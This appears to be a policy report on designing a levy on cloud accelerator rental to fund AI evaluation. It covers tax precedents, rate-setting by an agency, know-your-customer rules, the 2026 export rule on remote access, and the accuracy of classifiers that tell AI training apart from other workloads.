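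An evaluation levy should apply to all accelerator rental after its starting date, including rental under contracts signed earlier. Maryland charges no tax on ordinary contracts signed before July 1, 2025, even for services delivered and paid for later. This exemption includes extra years that the customer adds under an option in the original contract. Subscriptions are different because each payment counts as a new sale. Since accelerator contracts can run for five years, the same exemption in an evaluation levy would give developers a strong reason to sign long reservations just before the levy started.

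The provider would then need a legal right to add the levy to a fixed-price contract. Maryland gives sellers no such right. If a contract forbids the seller to charge the tax, the seller has to pay it itself.

A commentary in the National Law Review (2025) argues that the Internet Tax Freedom Act, a federal law that restricts state and local taxes on internet commerce, clearly overrides Maryland's tax on web hosting and data storage. It also calls the rules for multiple points of use certificates needlessly complex. The Comptroller of Maryland's *Technical Bulletin No. 54* (2025) notes that the state changed the application process within months. A levy passed by Congress would avoid the problem with federal law, but it could easily lead to similar problems with paperwork.

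The resale rule is also disputed because it can tax the same computing twice. A Maryland business that uses cloud computing to produce its own taxable service pays 3 percent on the computing, and its customers then pay 3 percent on a price that includes that cost. *Tech Cos. Pitch $200M Change To Md. Data Services Tax* (Talwani, 2026) reports that in February 2026 technology companies urged a state Senate panel to support a $200 million change that would exclude data services used in taxable services. An evaluation levy that left out model access would avoid this double charge.

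### What collection costs the provider

Providers with customers in Chicago or Maryland already have to put tax lines on invoices, handle certificates and file returns. A levy would also require them to keep a running total for each customer, report on customers below the threshold and separate accelerators from everything else. Most of this is a fixed cost, since the software is much the same for ten taxable customers as for a thousand.

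A provider with $10 billion of taxable rental above the threshold would collect $20 million a year, so even $500,000 in administrative costs would be 2.5 percent of the revenue. But a small firm whose only taxable customer spends $12 million would collect $4,000, which could easily be less than it pays its accountant to prepare the returns.

Lawmakers could let providers keep a share of what they collect. At 1 percent, the large provider would get $200,000 and the small one $40, so the allowance would barely help the firms that need it. Lawmakers would do better to excuse the smallest providers from collecting and have them send one report a year. Their few taxable customers could then pay the authority directly.

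### Letting an agency set the rate

The Universal Service Fund is another possible model. It subsidizes telephone and internet service for rural areas, low-income people, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Every company that provides interstate telecommunications must contribute. Unlike with the telephone excise tax, the company itself owes the money, but it may pass the cost on to its customers and usually does. The nonprofit Consumers' Research (2025) describes a Verizon bill with a separate line for a "Federal Universal Service Fee". Ramzanali lists expanding the fund as one way to tax data centers.

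The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), rather than Congress, sets the rate for these contributions. Each quarter, it divides the fund's expected expenses by the companies' expected revenue. The result, called the contribution factor, is the percentage of revenue each company pays. It was 25.2 percent in the first quarter of 2022. An evaluation fund could use the same method. If it expected $25 million in expenses and $12.5 billion in taxable rental for a quarter, the rate would be 0.2 percent.

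Consumers' Research challenged the contributions under the nondelegation doctrine, which forbids Congress from handing its lawmaking power to someone else. It argued that the contributions were taxes and that Congress therefore had to set a rate, a cap or some other numerical limit. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the challenge 6–3 in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025).

Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion applied the usual test of whether Congress has given the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The law requires contributions to be "sufficient" to support the programs. The Court read this as both a minimum and a maximum, so the FCC may not raise more than the programs need. The maximum is a real limit because the law also specifies whom the programs must help and restricts the subsidies to services that are essential, widely used and affordable.

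The Court had several reasons for not requiring a numerical limit. It had refused to create a stricter rule for taxes in 1928 and 1989. Requiring a numerical limit would also endanger the charges that fund bank regulators, including the Federal Reserve Board. And it would produce odd results, since a law with an enormous cap would pass while a law with tight limits in words would fail. The test is the same whether a charge is a tax or a fee.

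Congress could therefore probably let an agency adjust the rate of an evaluation levy every year. But a law that only required the agency to raise enough money "for AI evaluation" would be risky, because the Court relied heavily on the detail in the telecommunications law. A safer law would specify which models the fund must test, for which dangers, and what counts as a reasonable cost. It could also include a maximum rate. The majority didn't require one, but the three dissenting justices wanted a rate or a cap, and a maximum would also reassure customers with multi-year contracts.

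The ruling also covers the private company that runs the Universal Service Fund day to day. An association of telecommunications companies owns this company, which prepares the forecasts used to set the contribution factor. The Court accepted this arrangement because the FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and can revise its figures. Cloud providers could similarly estimate the year's rental for an evaluation fund, as long as a public agency made the final decision on the rate.

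## Using customer-identity rules to apply the levy

Each customer group gets one $10 million exemption, so the tax authority has to know which companies belong to the group and how much each spends. Banks do part of this work under know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require a business to verify who its customers are and often who owns them. The US government has been trying to extend such rules to cloud computing since 2021. None of its attempts would give the tax authority everything it needs to identify large customers, because they were designed to identify dangerous ones.

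### Tracing one customer group

In this invented example, the levy is again 0.2 percent on rental above $10 million. The parent company, Larch Holdings, rents nothing itself but owns three subsidiaries. Larch Research pays Provider A $9 million a year to rent accelerators for training models. Larch Apps pays Provider B $8 million to rent accelerators for running a chatbot. Larch Ireland pays $7 million to an independent reseller, which rents the chips from Provider A's data center in Dublin for $6 million.

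Each subsidiary spends less than $10 million, so on its own it would owe nothing. Together they spend $24 million, and the group owes $28,000.

Provider A first verifies Larch Research's legal identity by checking the company's name and registration number against a public register and confirming that the person who opened the account is authorized to sign for the company. Any KYC scheme would include these checks. Egan and Heim add that they should also stop an AI agent from renting chips on its own behalf, since the customer has to be a legitimate legal entity.

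The provider then asks who owns Larch Research and learns about Larch Holdings. It also records where the company is incorporated and headquartered, which affects whether the government can tax it and who can collect.

Provider A has no way of knowing that Larch Holdings also owns a customer of Provider B. KYC checks don't normally cover what a customer spends with a competitor. Provider A also can't see Larch Ireland, even though Larch Ireland's work runs on Provider A's chips, because the customer on its books is the reseller.

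The authority needs a central register to fill these gaps. Once a year, every provider and reseller would report each customer that spent more than $1 million with it, giving the customer's registration number, ultimate parent and taxable rental. The authority would then add up the taxable rental for each parent. Provider A, Provider B and the reseller would report $9 million, $8 million and $7 million, all under Larch Holdings. Provider A would also report the reseller's $6 million, but the resale certificate would keep that amount out of the total.

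Applying the levy depends on every provider identifying a customer's parent company in the same way. If one provider writes "Larch Holdings" and another "Larch Group", a computer may treat them as two customers. Financial regulators had this problem after the 2008 crisis and introduced the legal entity identifier, a 20-character code for each company that takes part in financial transactions. A levy could require these identifiers for every customer above the reporting limit and for its parent.

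The register also makes the certificate system described earlier enforceable. Suppose Larch names Provider A as the one provider to apply its exemption. Provider A charges no levy on its $9 million, Provider B charges $16,000 and the reseller charges $14,000. Larch gets $2,000 of that $30,000 back because it used only $9 million of its exemption. Without a register, Larch could give all three sellers a certificate and pay no levy.

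If Larch owned the reseller, it could have the reseller charge Larch Ireland $1 million. The rule should then ignore that internal price and count the $6 million that the reseller pays Provider A.

Groups also change during the year. Suppose Larch buys a company in July that has already spent $6 million on accelerators, and the company spends another $6 million by December. The simplest rule is to count only the second $6 million toward Larch's total. Otherwise Larch would owe a levy on computing that it neither used nor controlled.

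### The KYC proposals of 2023 and 2024

When Egan and Heim wrote in 2023, US cloud providers had no duty to verify a customer's identity before giving it access to advanced AI computing. They proposed a scheme, run under the Commerce Department, for customers whose total computation exceeded a threshold. Providers would collect identity information, watch for fraud, keep records and report customers that matched profiles the government considered high-risk. The government could then require providers to deny those customers access. Egan and Heim saw this as more precise than export controls on chips, because a provider can switch off rented computing at any time but nobody can recall a shipped chip.

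Their scheme would help with only part of the Larch case. It was designed for training frontier models and left inference for later, so it could miss Larch Apps and its chatbot. It would also send the government reports only on high-risk customers, while a levy needs reports on every large customer, regardless of risk.

Heim and colleagues described four roles for providers the following year. As securers, providers would protect models and data from theft. As record keepers, they would hold high-level information about who uses how much computing power. As verifiers, they would check customers' identities and some facts about their work, and as enforcers, they would restrict access for customers that break the rules.

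A levy relies mostly on record keeping and customer identity checks. Heim and colleagues treat reporting to the authorities as separate from all four roles, but it is essential for a levy. Without it, Provider A and Provider B could both keep perfect records and still not discover that Larch is one customer.

The paper also recommends that providers record and validate domestic customers whose computing use reaches frontier levels. This was a response to the government's plans, which covered only foreign customers.

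Those plans began in January 2021, when President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write identity rules for cloud customers. He signed the order after hackers linked to Russia had broken into government networks partly through Microsoft's cloud services, according to *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024). The department asked for comments that September, according to its export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security. President Biden's 2023 order on AI added a requirement to report foreigners who train large models, and the department published a proposed rule for both orders on January 29, 2024.

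*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), whose text is in AGORA, would have required each US provider to find out whether a new customer and all its beneficial owners were American. If they were, the rule would no longer have applied to that account. For a foreign customer, the provider would have had to obtain the customer's name, address, country of incorporation, beneficial owners, source of payment and contact details, and the IP addresses it used to access the service.

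With American owners, Larch Research and Larch Apps would have been excluded at the first step. Larch Ireland would have counted as foreign, and the reseller, if also foreign, would have had to check its identity. A US provider had to ensure that its foreign resellers ran the same identity checks. If it knew that a reseller had not fixed problems with those checks, it had 30 days to end the relationship.

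The proposal defined a beneficial owner as an individual who exercises substantial control over the customer or owns at least 25 percent of it. This definition is sensible for finding hidden criminals, but a levy that used it would group unrelated companies together. If a venture capitalist owned 25 percent of five unrelated startups, the five would share a single exemption. A levy should group companies only by control, such as more than half of the votes or the power to appoint most of the board. The levy also needs the names of any parent companies between the customer and its ultimate owner, but the proposal's definition covers only individuals.

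Even for foreign customers, the proposal would have left identity records with the providers instead of creating a central register. Providers would have kept the records for at least two years after a customer closed its account or last used it. Every year they would have sent the Commerce Department a description of their procedures, the number of their customers and a list of their foreign resellers, but not a full list of customers or any information about customers' bills.

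The proposal appears never to have been finalized. AGORA, a database of AI rules, still listed it as not enacted in March 2025. Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on model training. The identity checks are based on Trump's 2021 order, so the department could still revive them.

### The November 2026 rule

The Commerce Department instead issued an export rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026. The rule is meant to prevent certain foreign actors from using US computing technology to threaten national security, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Chinese companies that could not buy advanced American chips had been able to rent them from data centers in other countries.

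The rule controls the chips and servers that such data centers use. A company needs a license to export them or transfer them abroad if it knows they will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million aggregate TPP of computing power to a company from a restricted country. The restricted countries are Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea. "Knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out, so a supplier can't avoid the rule by not asking questions.

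A company counts as restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of these countries. If a company in Beijing bought Larch Holdings, Larch Ireland would become a restricted customer, although it would still be an Irish company. Larch Ireland would probably stay below the threshold of about 750 H100s, however, because its $7 million rents about 290 at $2.74 an hour each.

An operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's chips between connected sites, because the rule combines the computing power of "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. If a restricted customer uses 500 H100s at each of two linked sites, each site provides about 8 million TPP, and the total under the rule is about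 16 million. A levy based on spending wouldn't need this test, because it would apply to a group's total bills wherever the chips are.

The rule also covers access through an intermediary, such as a reseller. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says it even covers a developer that trains or provides models for a restricted company. Operators may therefore have to find out who their customers' customers are, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give them the right to ask. A levy would have the same problem with resellers, so the law should require buyers to disclose their ownership regardless of their contracts.

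Data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. To do this, a chip exporter must obtain and keep records of the checks that the data center has made, according to the National Law Review (2026). It must also tell the recipient that a later change in how the chips are used may require a license. Katten explains that if the data center won't provide the information, the government presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use.

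Data centers that were already providing restricted customers with more than the threshold before the rule appeared have 90 days from the effective date, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Morrison Foerster reports that those that continue without one "face future export restrictions".

### What the export rule leaves out

The rule is an export control, and it doesn't impose a charge or require anyone to report a rental bill. It doesn't require a data center in Virginia to identify an American developer that rents its chips. Abroad, an operator can stop investigating a customer once it is satisfied that the customer has no connection to a restricted country. In Larch's case, the Dublin operator's file could contain only the words "no restricted ownership", and a tax authority couldn't learn anything about Larch Apps from that.

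The rule's closest equivalent to a register is a monthly report on chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. These shipments generally need a license, but recipients with a US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the supplier files the report. According to the National Law Review, it must name the parties and their ultimate parents, and state the quantity of chips and their total processing performance (TPP). The Commerce Department will therefore learn which American groups receive chips in these five countries, but not who rents the chips afterward or at what price.

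| What the levy needs | January 2024 proposal | November 2026 rule | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal identity | Foreign customers of US providers | Customers of data centers abroad, to rule out restricted companies | Domestic customers |
| Ultimate owner | Individuals with control or at least 25 percent | Whether the owner or ultimate parent is from a restricted country | The name of every large customer's parent |
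| Location | Address, country of incorporation and place of use | Headquarters of the customer and its parent | The same facts for domestic customers |
| Related customers | No matching between providers | No matching between unrelated providers | A central register |
| Spending at other providers | Not covered | Not covered | Rental reports from all providers |

The rule makes it cheaper to trace who owns each customer, which is one part of running a levy. Providers with data centers abroad now have to do this, and they could use much the same staff and software for American customers.

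It also suggests how to deal with customers that refuse to name their parent. Under the export rule, a data center can lose its supply of chips over a refusal. A levy could use a much milder version, in which the provider charges an unidentified customer from the first dollar. Most honest companies would then name their parent promptly. Larch Ireland would pay $14,000 on its $7 million until it identified Larch Holdings, and the authority would then refund anything Larch Ireland didn't owe.

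But Congress should put a duty to identify customers in the levy law itself, rather than make the levy depend on the export rule. WilmerHale notes that the agency had previously advised that export regulations did not apply to providing computing capacity. The agency had also supported a bill on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. If a court decided that the agency had exceeded its powers, a levy that relied on the rule's identity checks would lose them.

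### Britain's levy on firms that check their customers

Britain already ties a levy to know-your-customer (KYC) rules. Its anti-money-laundering rules require banks, casinos, accountants, estate agents and other businesses to check their customers. The Finance Act 2022 introduced an economic crime levy on these businesses to help pay for the government's work against money laundering. The levy was meant to raise about £100 million a year.

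The amount a firm pays depends on its UK revenue. When the levy began, firms with revenue below £10.2 million paid nothing, those with up to £36 million paid £10,000 a year, those with up to £1 billion paid £36,000, and larger firms paid £250,000. Parliament has since raised the charge for the largest firms. The Financial Conduct Authority and the Gambling Commission collect from the firms they supervise, and the tax office, HMRC, collects from the rest.

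The firms that had to pay were already on lists kept by the British government's supervisors, so the government did not have to search for them. It also did not need to examine their invoices, because a firm only has to know which band its revenue falls into. The United States would have no such list for an evaluation levy unless Congress first required cloud providers to register.

The British levy is also a charge on the firms that carry out the checks. An equivalent for AI would charge cloud providers by size band, not their customers. This would be much simpler, because nobody would have to identify Larch or maintain the central register. But a provider could pass the cost on to all its customers, including those that only store files or simulate the climate. The largest developers would then pay a smaller share of the cost of testing their own models.

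Size bands also make the amount owed jump at each boundary, which taxing only the amount above a threshold avoids. In the original British scheme, a firm whose revenue rose from just below £1 billion to just above it owed another £214,000. The levy also applies to each company separately, so a group of three firms with £9 million in revenue each pays nothing. Larch would avoid the levy in the same way. Even if related companies are on a list of regulated companies, they remain separate taxpayers unless the law groups them.

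### Privacy, trade secrets and the use of security data

The 2024 proposal met strong resistance from the industry. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, told the Commerce Department that it had "grave concerns" about the effects on internet users' sensitive personal and commercial information. ITIF, a think tank, shared the government's goal but argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the proposed solutions would be ineffective.

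Identity checks are probably more effective for a levy than for catching hackers. A hacker can do damage with a small account, a false name and a stolen credit card, but a customer that rents $20 million of accelerators has to negotiate a contract and pay from a real bank account, often in advance. The customer can still hide the connection between its subsidiaries, but each one that passes as independent gains at most one extra exemption, worth $20,000 a year. A $50 million threshold would raise that to $100,000, and a higher rate would raise it further, so Congress would have to be stricter about ownership if it increased either.

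A levy also requires much less personal information than the 2024 proposal would have collected. The authority would not need the internet addresses or telephone numbers of a customer's employees, and a reporting limit of $1 million would exclude almost all individuals. The authority would still sometimes need a private person's name. For example, if one founder owned Larch Research and Larch Apps directly, only the founder's identity would connect the two companies.

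Egan and Heim argue that their approach can work without privacy trade-offs, because providers already know how much computing each customer uses. That is a good answer to the fear that providers will start to watch their customers more closely, but it doesn't settle whether the government should have the information too. A central register would give the government a list of what every large developer spends.

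Such a list could reveal trade secrets. If Larch Research's rental jumped from $2 million in one quarter to $20 million in the next, a competitor could guess that it had started a large training run. Allison and Triolo report that a group of French AI experts warned President Macron that the American plans could expose trade secrets. But those plans would have made providers report how much computing a training run was expected to use, when it would start and finish, and details of the model itself. A levy can work with a single total for the year, so it doesn't need detailed usage data, which can also show what kind of job a customer is running.

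Disclosing customers' bills to cloud providers may be a greater worry than disclosing them to the government. Google and Amazon develop their own models and rent chips to companies that compete with them. They should not learn through the levy what a customer pays other providers. The authority could add up the bills and tell each provider only whether to apply the exemption. Provider B would know that it must charge Larch Apps the levy from the first dollar, but it would not see Provider A's $9 million bill.

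The objection to using security data for tax is harder to answer. A company that discloses its owners to help the government find hostile foreign actors may be less candid if the same form can increase its tax bill. The 2024 proposal's limits on sharing would not necessarily have stopped tax authorities from using the records, because they allowed any otherwise lawful access. Foreign customers may also fear that American security agencies will read their tax records. Allison and Triolo compare the cloud plans with the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law that made it easier for US courts to obtain data held abroad and caused a political backlash in France.

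The November rule won't reassure anyone who worries about this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. The IRS is part of the Treasury.

The best protection is to keep the two sets of records apart, even though providers would have to report some facts twice. The levy law could let the tax authority ask the export agency whether two companies have the same parent, but give it no access to the reasons for a security investigation. US tax law already partly limits what security agencies can get from the IRS, because it forbids the IRS to disclose tax returns except in listed cases, some of which involve criminal or terrorism investigations. Congress could go further for this register and require a court order before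 any agency sees what a particular customer spent.

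## Telling AI training from other workloads

With a central register, the tax authority would know which companies rent accelerators on a large scale and how much they pay, but not what they run. It would need to know what they run only if the law exempts some work, such as climate simulation, or applies the levy only to training AI models. A customer group that rents $40 million of accelerators a year would then owe either $60,000, at the hypothetical rate used so far, or nothing, depending on what it ran.

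### What a provider can see

Cloud providers don't normally read their customers' code or data, but they learn a good deal without it. Their billing records show which chips a customer has, how many and for how long. Heim and colleagues consider these figures very difficult or impossible for a customer to alter. Providers also measure how much power the machines draw and how much data they exchange, to keep their clusters working properly. Some record how busy each chip is and how fast it moves data in and out of its memory. In interviews in late 2023 and early 2024, six providers told Heim and colleagues that they often collect such data to improve their services.

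Billing records alone rule out most customers as frontier developers. President Biden's AI order, since revoked, required reports on training runs of more than 10^26 operations. Heim and colleagues calculate that such a run would take about 60,000 H100s for 90 days. At $2.74 per chip per hour, renting them would cost about $355 million. A customer with a $15 million bill can't have done a training run that large.

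The other measurements help narrow down what a large customer is doing. Heavy traffic between machines suggests they are working on one job together, while constant traffic to and from the internet suggests they are serving users. Weeks of steady, nearly full use suggest a single long computation.

### Why large training runs look different

Training repeats the same step many thousands of times. In each step, the chips run a batch of examples through the model, calculate how each of the model's internal numbers contributed to its errors, and adjust those numbers. In a large run, thousands of chips do this together and must exchange results before continuing. According to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), this creates a regular rhythm in the electricity supply, as a high-power phase of computing alternates with a low-power phase of communication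 about once a second. In the paper's model of this cycle, computing takes up 55 to 80 percent of the time, and the power draw falls by about 30 percent during communication.

Unlike inference, training calculates the model's errors and adjusts its weights. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that these steps make training use about three times as much energy per token as inference. The load from inference also depends on when users send requests. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training as thousands of accelerators running near their rated power for days or months, and the load from inference as varying at random.

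Engineers already plan around this difference. They can often overbook the power supply, connecting more servers than it could support at full load, because the servers rarely all peak at once. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites an earlier study of cloud data centers that found room for about 21 percent overbooking with inference but only 3 percent with training, where the chips peak together.

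Rendering is usually easy to tell from training because each frame of a film can be computed separately, so the machines exchange little data. Scientific simulation is harder to distinguish. A climate model divides the atmosphere into cells, and the machines exchange results for neighboring cells after every time step, which can produce a cycle much like that of training. Kimpson and colleagues detect training by its regular schedule, and they warn that ordinary computing loops and large batches of inference that no user is waiting for can also set off their detector.

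Jobs that mix training with generation weaken the distinction further. In reinforcement learning, a developer has the model generate many answers, scores them and uses the scores to adjust the model. Generating the answers is the same computation as ordinary inference, although its only purpose is training. A cluster could spend most of a month generating text for a single training project. If the law counted only the adjustment steps as training, the tax would miss most of that month's bill. Counting everything done for the sake of training would make the tax depend on the customer's purpose, which no meter measures.

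Training and inference can also share chips. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026) models a data center in which inference gets priority on a pool of GPUs and batch jobs use whatever is left. A customer with this setup might use the same chips to serve users at noon and train at midnight, so a levy on training alone would require splitting the bill by the hour.

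If the levy exempted science, even a perfect classifier for AI training would flag some exempt work. Some weather forecasters, for example, now train neural networks instead of running traditional simulations, and this work is physically the same as other AI training.

### How accurate classifiers are

In earlier research, classifiers told AI workloads apart with about 95 percent accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubted that this accuracy would carry over to commercial clouds, because the researchers had mostly run the workloads themselves, on a few hardware configurations. They also warned that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

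Rahman and Tajdari report better results from a larger test. They carried out 1,404 runs of training, inference and non-AI work on nine models of Nvidia GPU, using up to eight chips at a time. The non-AI work included physics simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Once a second, they recorded nine readings that the chips already supply, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. They built a classifier that combines the results of 400 decision trees to identify whether a run is training. It was right 98.2 percent of the time, missing about 1 percent of training and wrongly flagging about 3 percent of everything else.

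The classifier also worked on unfamiliar hardware. When Rahman and Tajdari built it without data from one GPU model and then tested it on that model, it classified more than 99 percent of undisguised work correctly. This would be useful for a levy, since providers keep installing new chips.

A provider can take these readings itself, but they are only as reliable as the software that reports them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided relying on that software by clamping a probe around the power cable of an H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, and sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. But they tested only one H200, and a frontier training run uses tens of thousands of chips. Fitting and guarding probes in every data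 center would also be a lot of work for a levy of 0.2 percent.

Kimpson and colleagues' method needs only one meter for a whole data center. In tests on simulated data, it detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Their model of inference has not been checked against real measurements. They also assume that one job gets 90 percent of the peak power available for AI work, which may never happen in a cloud data center with dozens of customers. A meter on the building also couldn't show which customer should pay the levy.

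The 1 percent false-alarm rate applies to each five-minute window, so a data center that wasn't training would set off about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the windows before they raise an alarm. This produced three false alarms over 2,000 simulated days without a large training run. A provider could do the same with a year of readings, but this helps only with intermittent mistakes, and a simulation workload that resembles training will probably do so all year.

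### Customers with a reason to mislead

Customers can alter training workloads to disguise them, and all three 2026 studies tested this. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier recognized 43 to 87 percent of the hardest disguised jobs when it had not been trained on that kind of disguise, and all of them when it had. Gargiulo and Kulp tried four disguises. They caught at least 99 percent of the training that used three of them, but the fourth was much harder to detect until they added a special rule. The most effective disguise Kimpson and colleagues found escaped detection in 13 percent of day-long simulated runs.

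The researchers acted as the dishonest customer. None of the studies involved a real customer with money at stake or tested whether customers tell the truth when asked what they are running.

When a levy is small, the cost of disguising training matters more than how well the disguise works. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. Even at 28 percent, training that would normally need $40 million of rental would need about $16 million more, to avoid a levy of $60,000. Kimpson and colleagues found that their most effective disguises required 93 to 267 percent more computing to get the same result, but they measured this only on a very small model.

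A false statement on a form, by contrast, costs nothing unless someone checks it. Lawmakers should worry more about false declarations than about disguised workloads, at least while the levy stays low. An export ban or a limit on training would give customers a much stronger reason to disguise training.

### What a 5 percent error rate does to 1,000 accounts

Suppose cloud providers have 1,000 large accounts, of which 100 are used to train AI models. A test that catches 90 percent of the training accounts and clears 95 percent of the rest would flag 90 training accounts and 45 others. A third of the flags would be wrong, and the test would miss ten training accounts.

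The test classifies about 945 of the 1,000 accounts correctly, so its maker could truthfully claim 94.5 percent accuracy. The flags are much less reliable than that because other accounts outnumber training accounts nine to one, and even a small error rate among them produces many false flags. If 500 of the 1,000 accounts were training accounts, the same test would flag 475, and only 25 of those, about 5 percent, would be wrong. The real share of training accounts could be quite high among the largest customers, since few businesses that don't train AI need so many accelerators.

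A better classifier reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, the test would flag about 126 of the original 1,000 accounts, 28 of them wrongly. These figures are rough because they measured the rates on 30-second stretches of work, not whole accounts.

### Four rules for the same accounts

Suppose also that each of the 1,000 accounts belongs to a separate group that rents $40 million of computing a year, so each owes $60,000 if its work is taxable. If the levy applies only to training, the correct total is $6 million. Lawmakers could try to collect it in three ways, or they could stop distinguishing training from other work and charge everyone.

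| Rule | Accounts charged | What the authority has to check | Levy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic classification | 135 | Appeals from 45 wrongly charged accounts | $5.4 million after successful appeals |
| Declaration with audit | 98 | 63 suspicious declarations | $5.9 million |
| Charge all large rental | 1,000 | Nothing about the type of work | $60 million |
| Charge all, refund exempt uses | 1,000 at first | 900 refund claims | $6 million if every claim is honest |

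Under automatic classification, the levy falls on any customer the classifier flags. Customers wouldn't know in advance whether they would owe it, and a provider would struggle to explain to a court how 400 decision trees produced a tax bill. Someone would also have to set the threshold for flagging an account. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator to accept more false alarms in order to miss less training, and a provider to prefer fewer so as not to upset its customers.

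Under declaration with audit, each customer states what it uses the accelerators for, and the provider tests the statements. If 80 of the 100 training customers tell the truth, as assumed in the table, the provider runs the test on the other 920 accounts and flags 18 of the 20 that lied and 45 that didn't. An auditor then reviews those 63, clears the honest ones and charges the rest the levy.

The test still makes the 45 mistakes, but each now leads to questions instead of a $60,000 bill. Heim and colleagues recommend a similar combination of declarations, automatic checks and follow-up investigations. An auditor could ask for project plans, job records and a description of the software, which would also help with reinforcement learning and other mixed jobs. The provider should tell the authority only the result of its test, because detailed power recordings are themselves sensitive. Gargiulo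 and Kulp cite attacks that used physical signals to recover a model's design and internal numbers.

Charging the levy on all large accelerator rental removes the need to answer these questions. It also raises ten times as much money from the same 1,000 accounts, so lawmakers who wanted only $6 million could cut the rate to 0.015 percent. Each account would then owe $6,000 on its $40 million of rental. Climate scientists might spend more than that applying for an exemption.

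With refunds, the authority collects the levy from every customer, and a customer has to prove that its work is exempt to get the money back. In the example, 900 of the 1,000 customers would have to claim refunds, and the authority would return nine of every ten dollars it collected. Refunds make more sense when most of the work is taxable and only a few customers are exempt.

### What diesel has that computing lacks

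The US diesel tax also depends on how the fuel is used. The federal tax is 24.4 cents a gallon for diesel used in road vehicles, but farmers don't owe it on diesel they burn in their tractors. A farmer who buys taxed diesel can claim the tax back. Suppliers can also sell diesel tax-free for exempt uses if they dye it red. The dye lets inspectors see when a truck has untaxed fuel in its tank. The penalty is $1,000 or $10 a gallon, whichever is greater.

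*Measuring Illegal Activity and the Effects of Regulatory Innovation* (2008), by the economists Justin Marion and Erich Muehlegger, found that sales of taxed diesel rose by about a quarter after the dye was introduced in October 1993. Sales of untaxed heating oil, which is almost the same product, fell by a similar amount. Before the dye, many buyers had evidently said they were buying heating oil and put it in their trucks.

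Accelerators can't be dyed to mark them as exempt, as some untaxed diesel is, and an H100 looks the same whatever it has been running. The nearest equivalent would be for providers to offer exempt customers a cluster unsuitable for training, for example one with slow connections between machines. That would work for rendering, where the machines rarely need to communicate, but not for climate simulation, which needs fast connections for much the same reason that training does.

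Computing has no equivalent of the dye that marks untaxed diesel, so an exemption from an evaluation levy would rely on paperwork, as the diesel exemption did before 1993. Companies would have less reason to cheat, because the levy would be only 0.2 percent of the price and the fuel tax was a far larger share. But false claims would be harder to detect. Auditors can compare a farmer's fuel claim with the number of tractors and acres on the farm. A company with 2,000 accelerators could use all of them for either simulation or training, so counting them wouldn't show which it had done.

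### Europe's levies on private copying

Many European countries let people copy music and films for private use and compensate the artists with a levy on blank discs, memory cards, phones and other products that can store copies. The manufacturer or seller usually pays the levy and passes it on in the price. Like accelerators, these products can be used both for things a levy is meant to cover and for things it isn't. A blank disc can hold an album or a company's accounts, and nobody can tell at the time of sale which it will be.

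The EU Court of Justice dealt with this in *Padawan v SGAE* (2010). Padawan, a Spanish company, sold blank discs and MP3 players. SGAE, an organization that collects money for artists, demanded the private copying levy on all of them, including those sold to businesses. The court held that a country may not charge the levy indiscriminately on products that private individuals don't receive and that are clearly reserved for uses other than private copying. But when an individual buys a disc, nobody has to prove that he copied anything onto it, because the law may presume that he uses all of the product's functions.

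The court looked mainly at who the buyer was, which a shop can find out, rather than at what ended up on the disc. A levy on accelerators could use the same kind of presumption. All large rentals would count as AI work unless the customer was on a short list of exempt organizations, such as national weather services and public universities. A weather service could then train any number of neural networks without anyone having to classify them. The rule would be unfair in some cases. A private company that simulates the climate would pay the levy, while a university that trained a very large chatbot would be exempt unless the law excluded such training from the exemption.

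After *Padawan*, the court considered refunds in *Amazon v Austro-Mechana* (2013). Austria charged the levy on the first sale of blank media to anyone and repaid buyers who didn't owe it. The court accepted that a country could do this if practical difficulties justified it, as long as the right to a refund was effective and getting one was not excessively difficult. This is also a good test for the fourth rule in the table, because a refund would do little to exempt a company that had to reveal its simulation code to get it or received it three years late.

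In *Austro-Mechana v Strato* (2022), an Austrian collecting society sought the levy from Strato, a German company that rents online storage space. The court held that the rules on private copying also cover copies in the cloud. But a country doesn't have to charge the cloud provider if it compensates the artists in some other way, such as through the levy on the phones and computers people use to make the copies.

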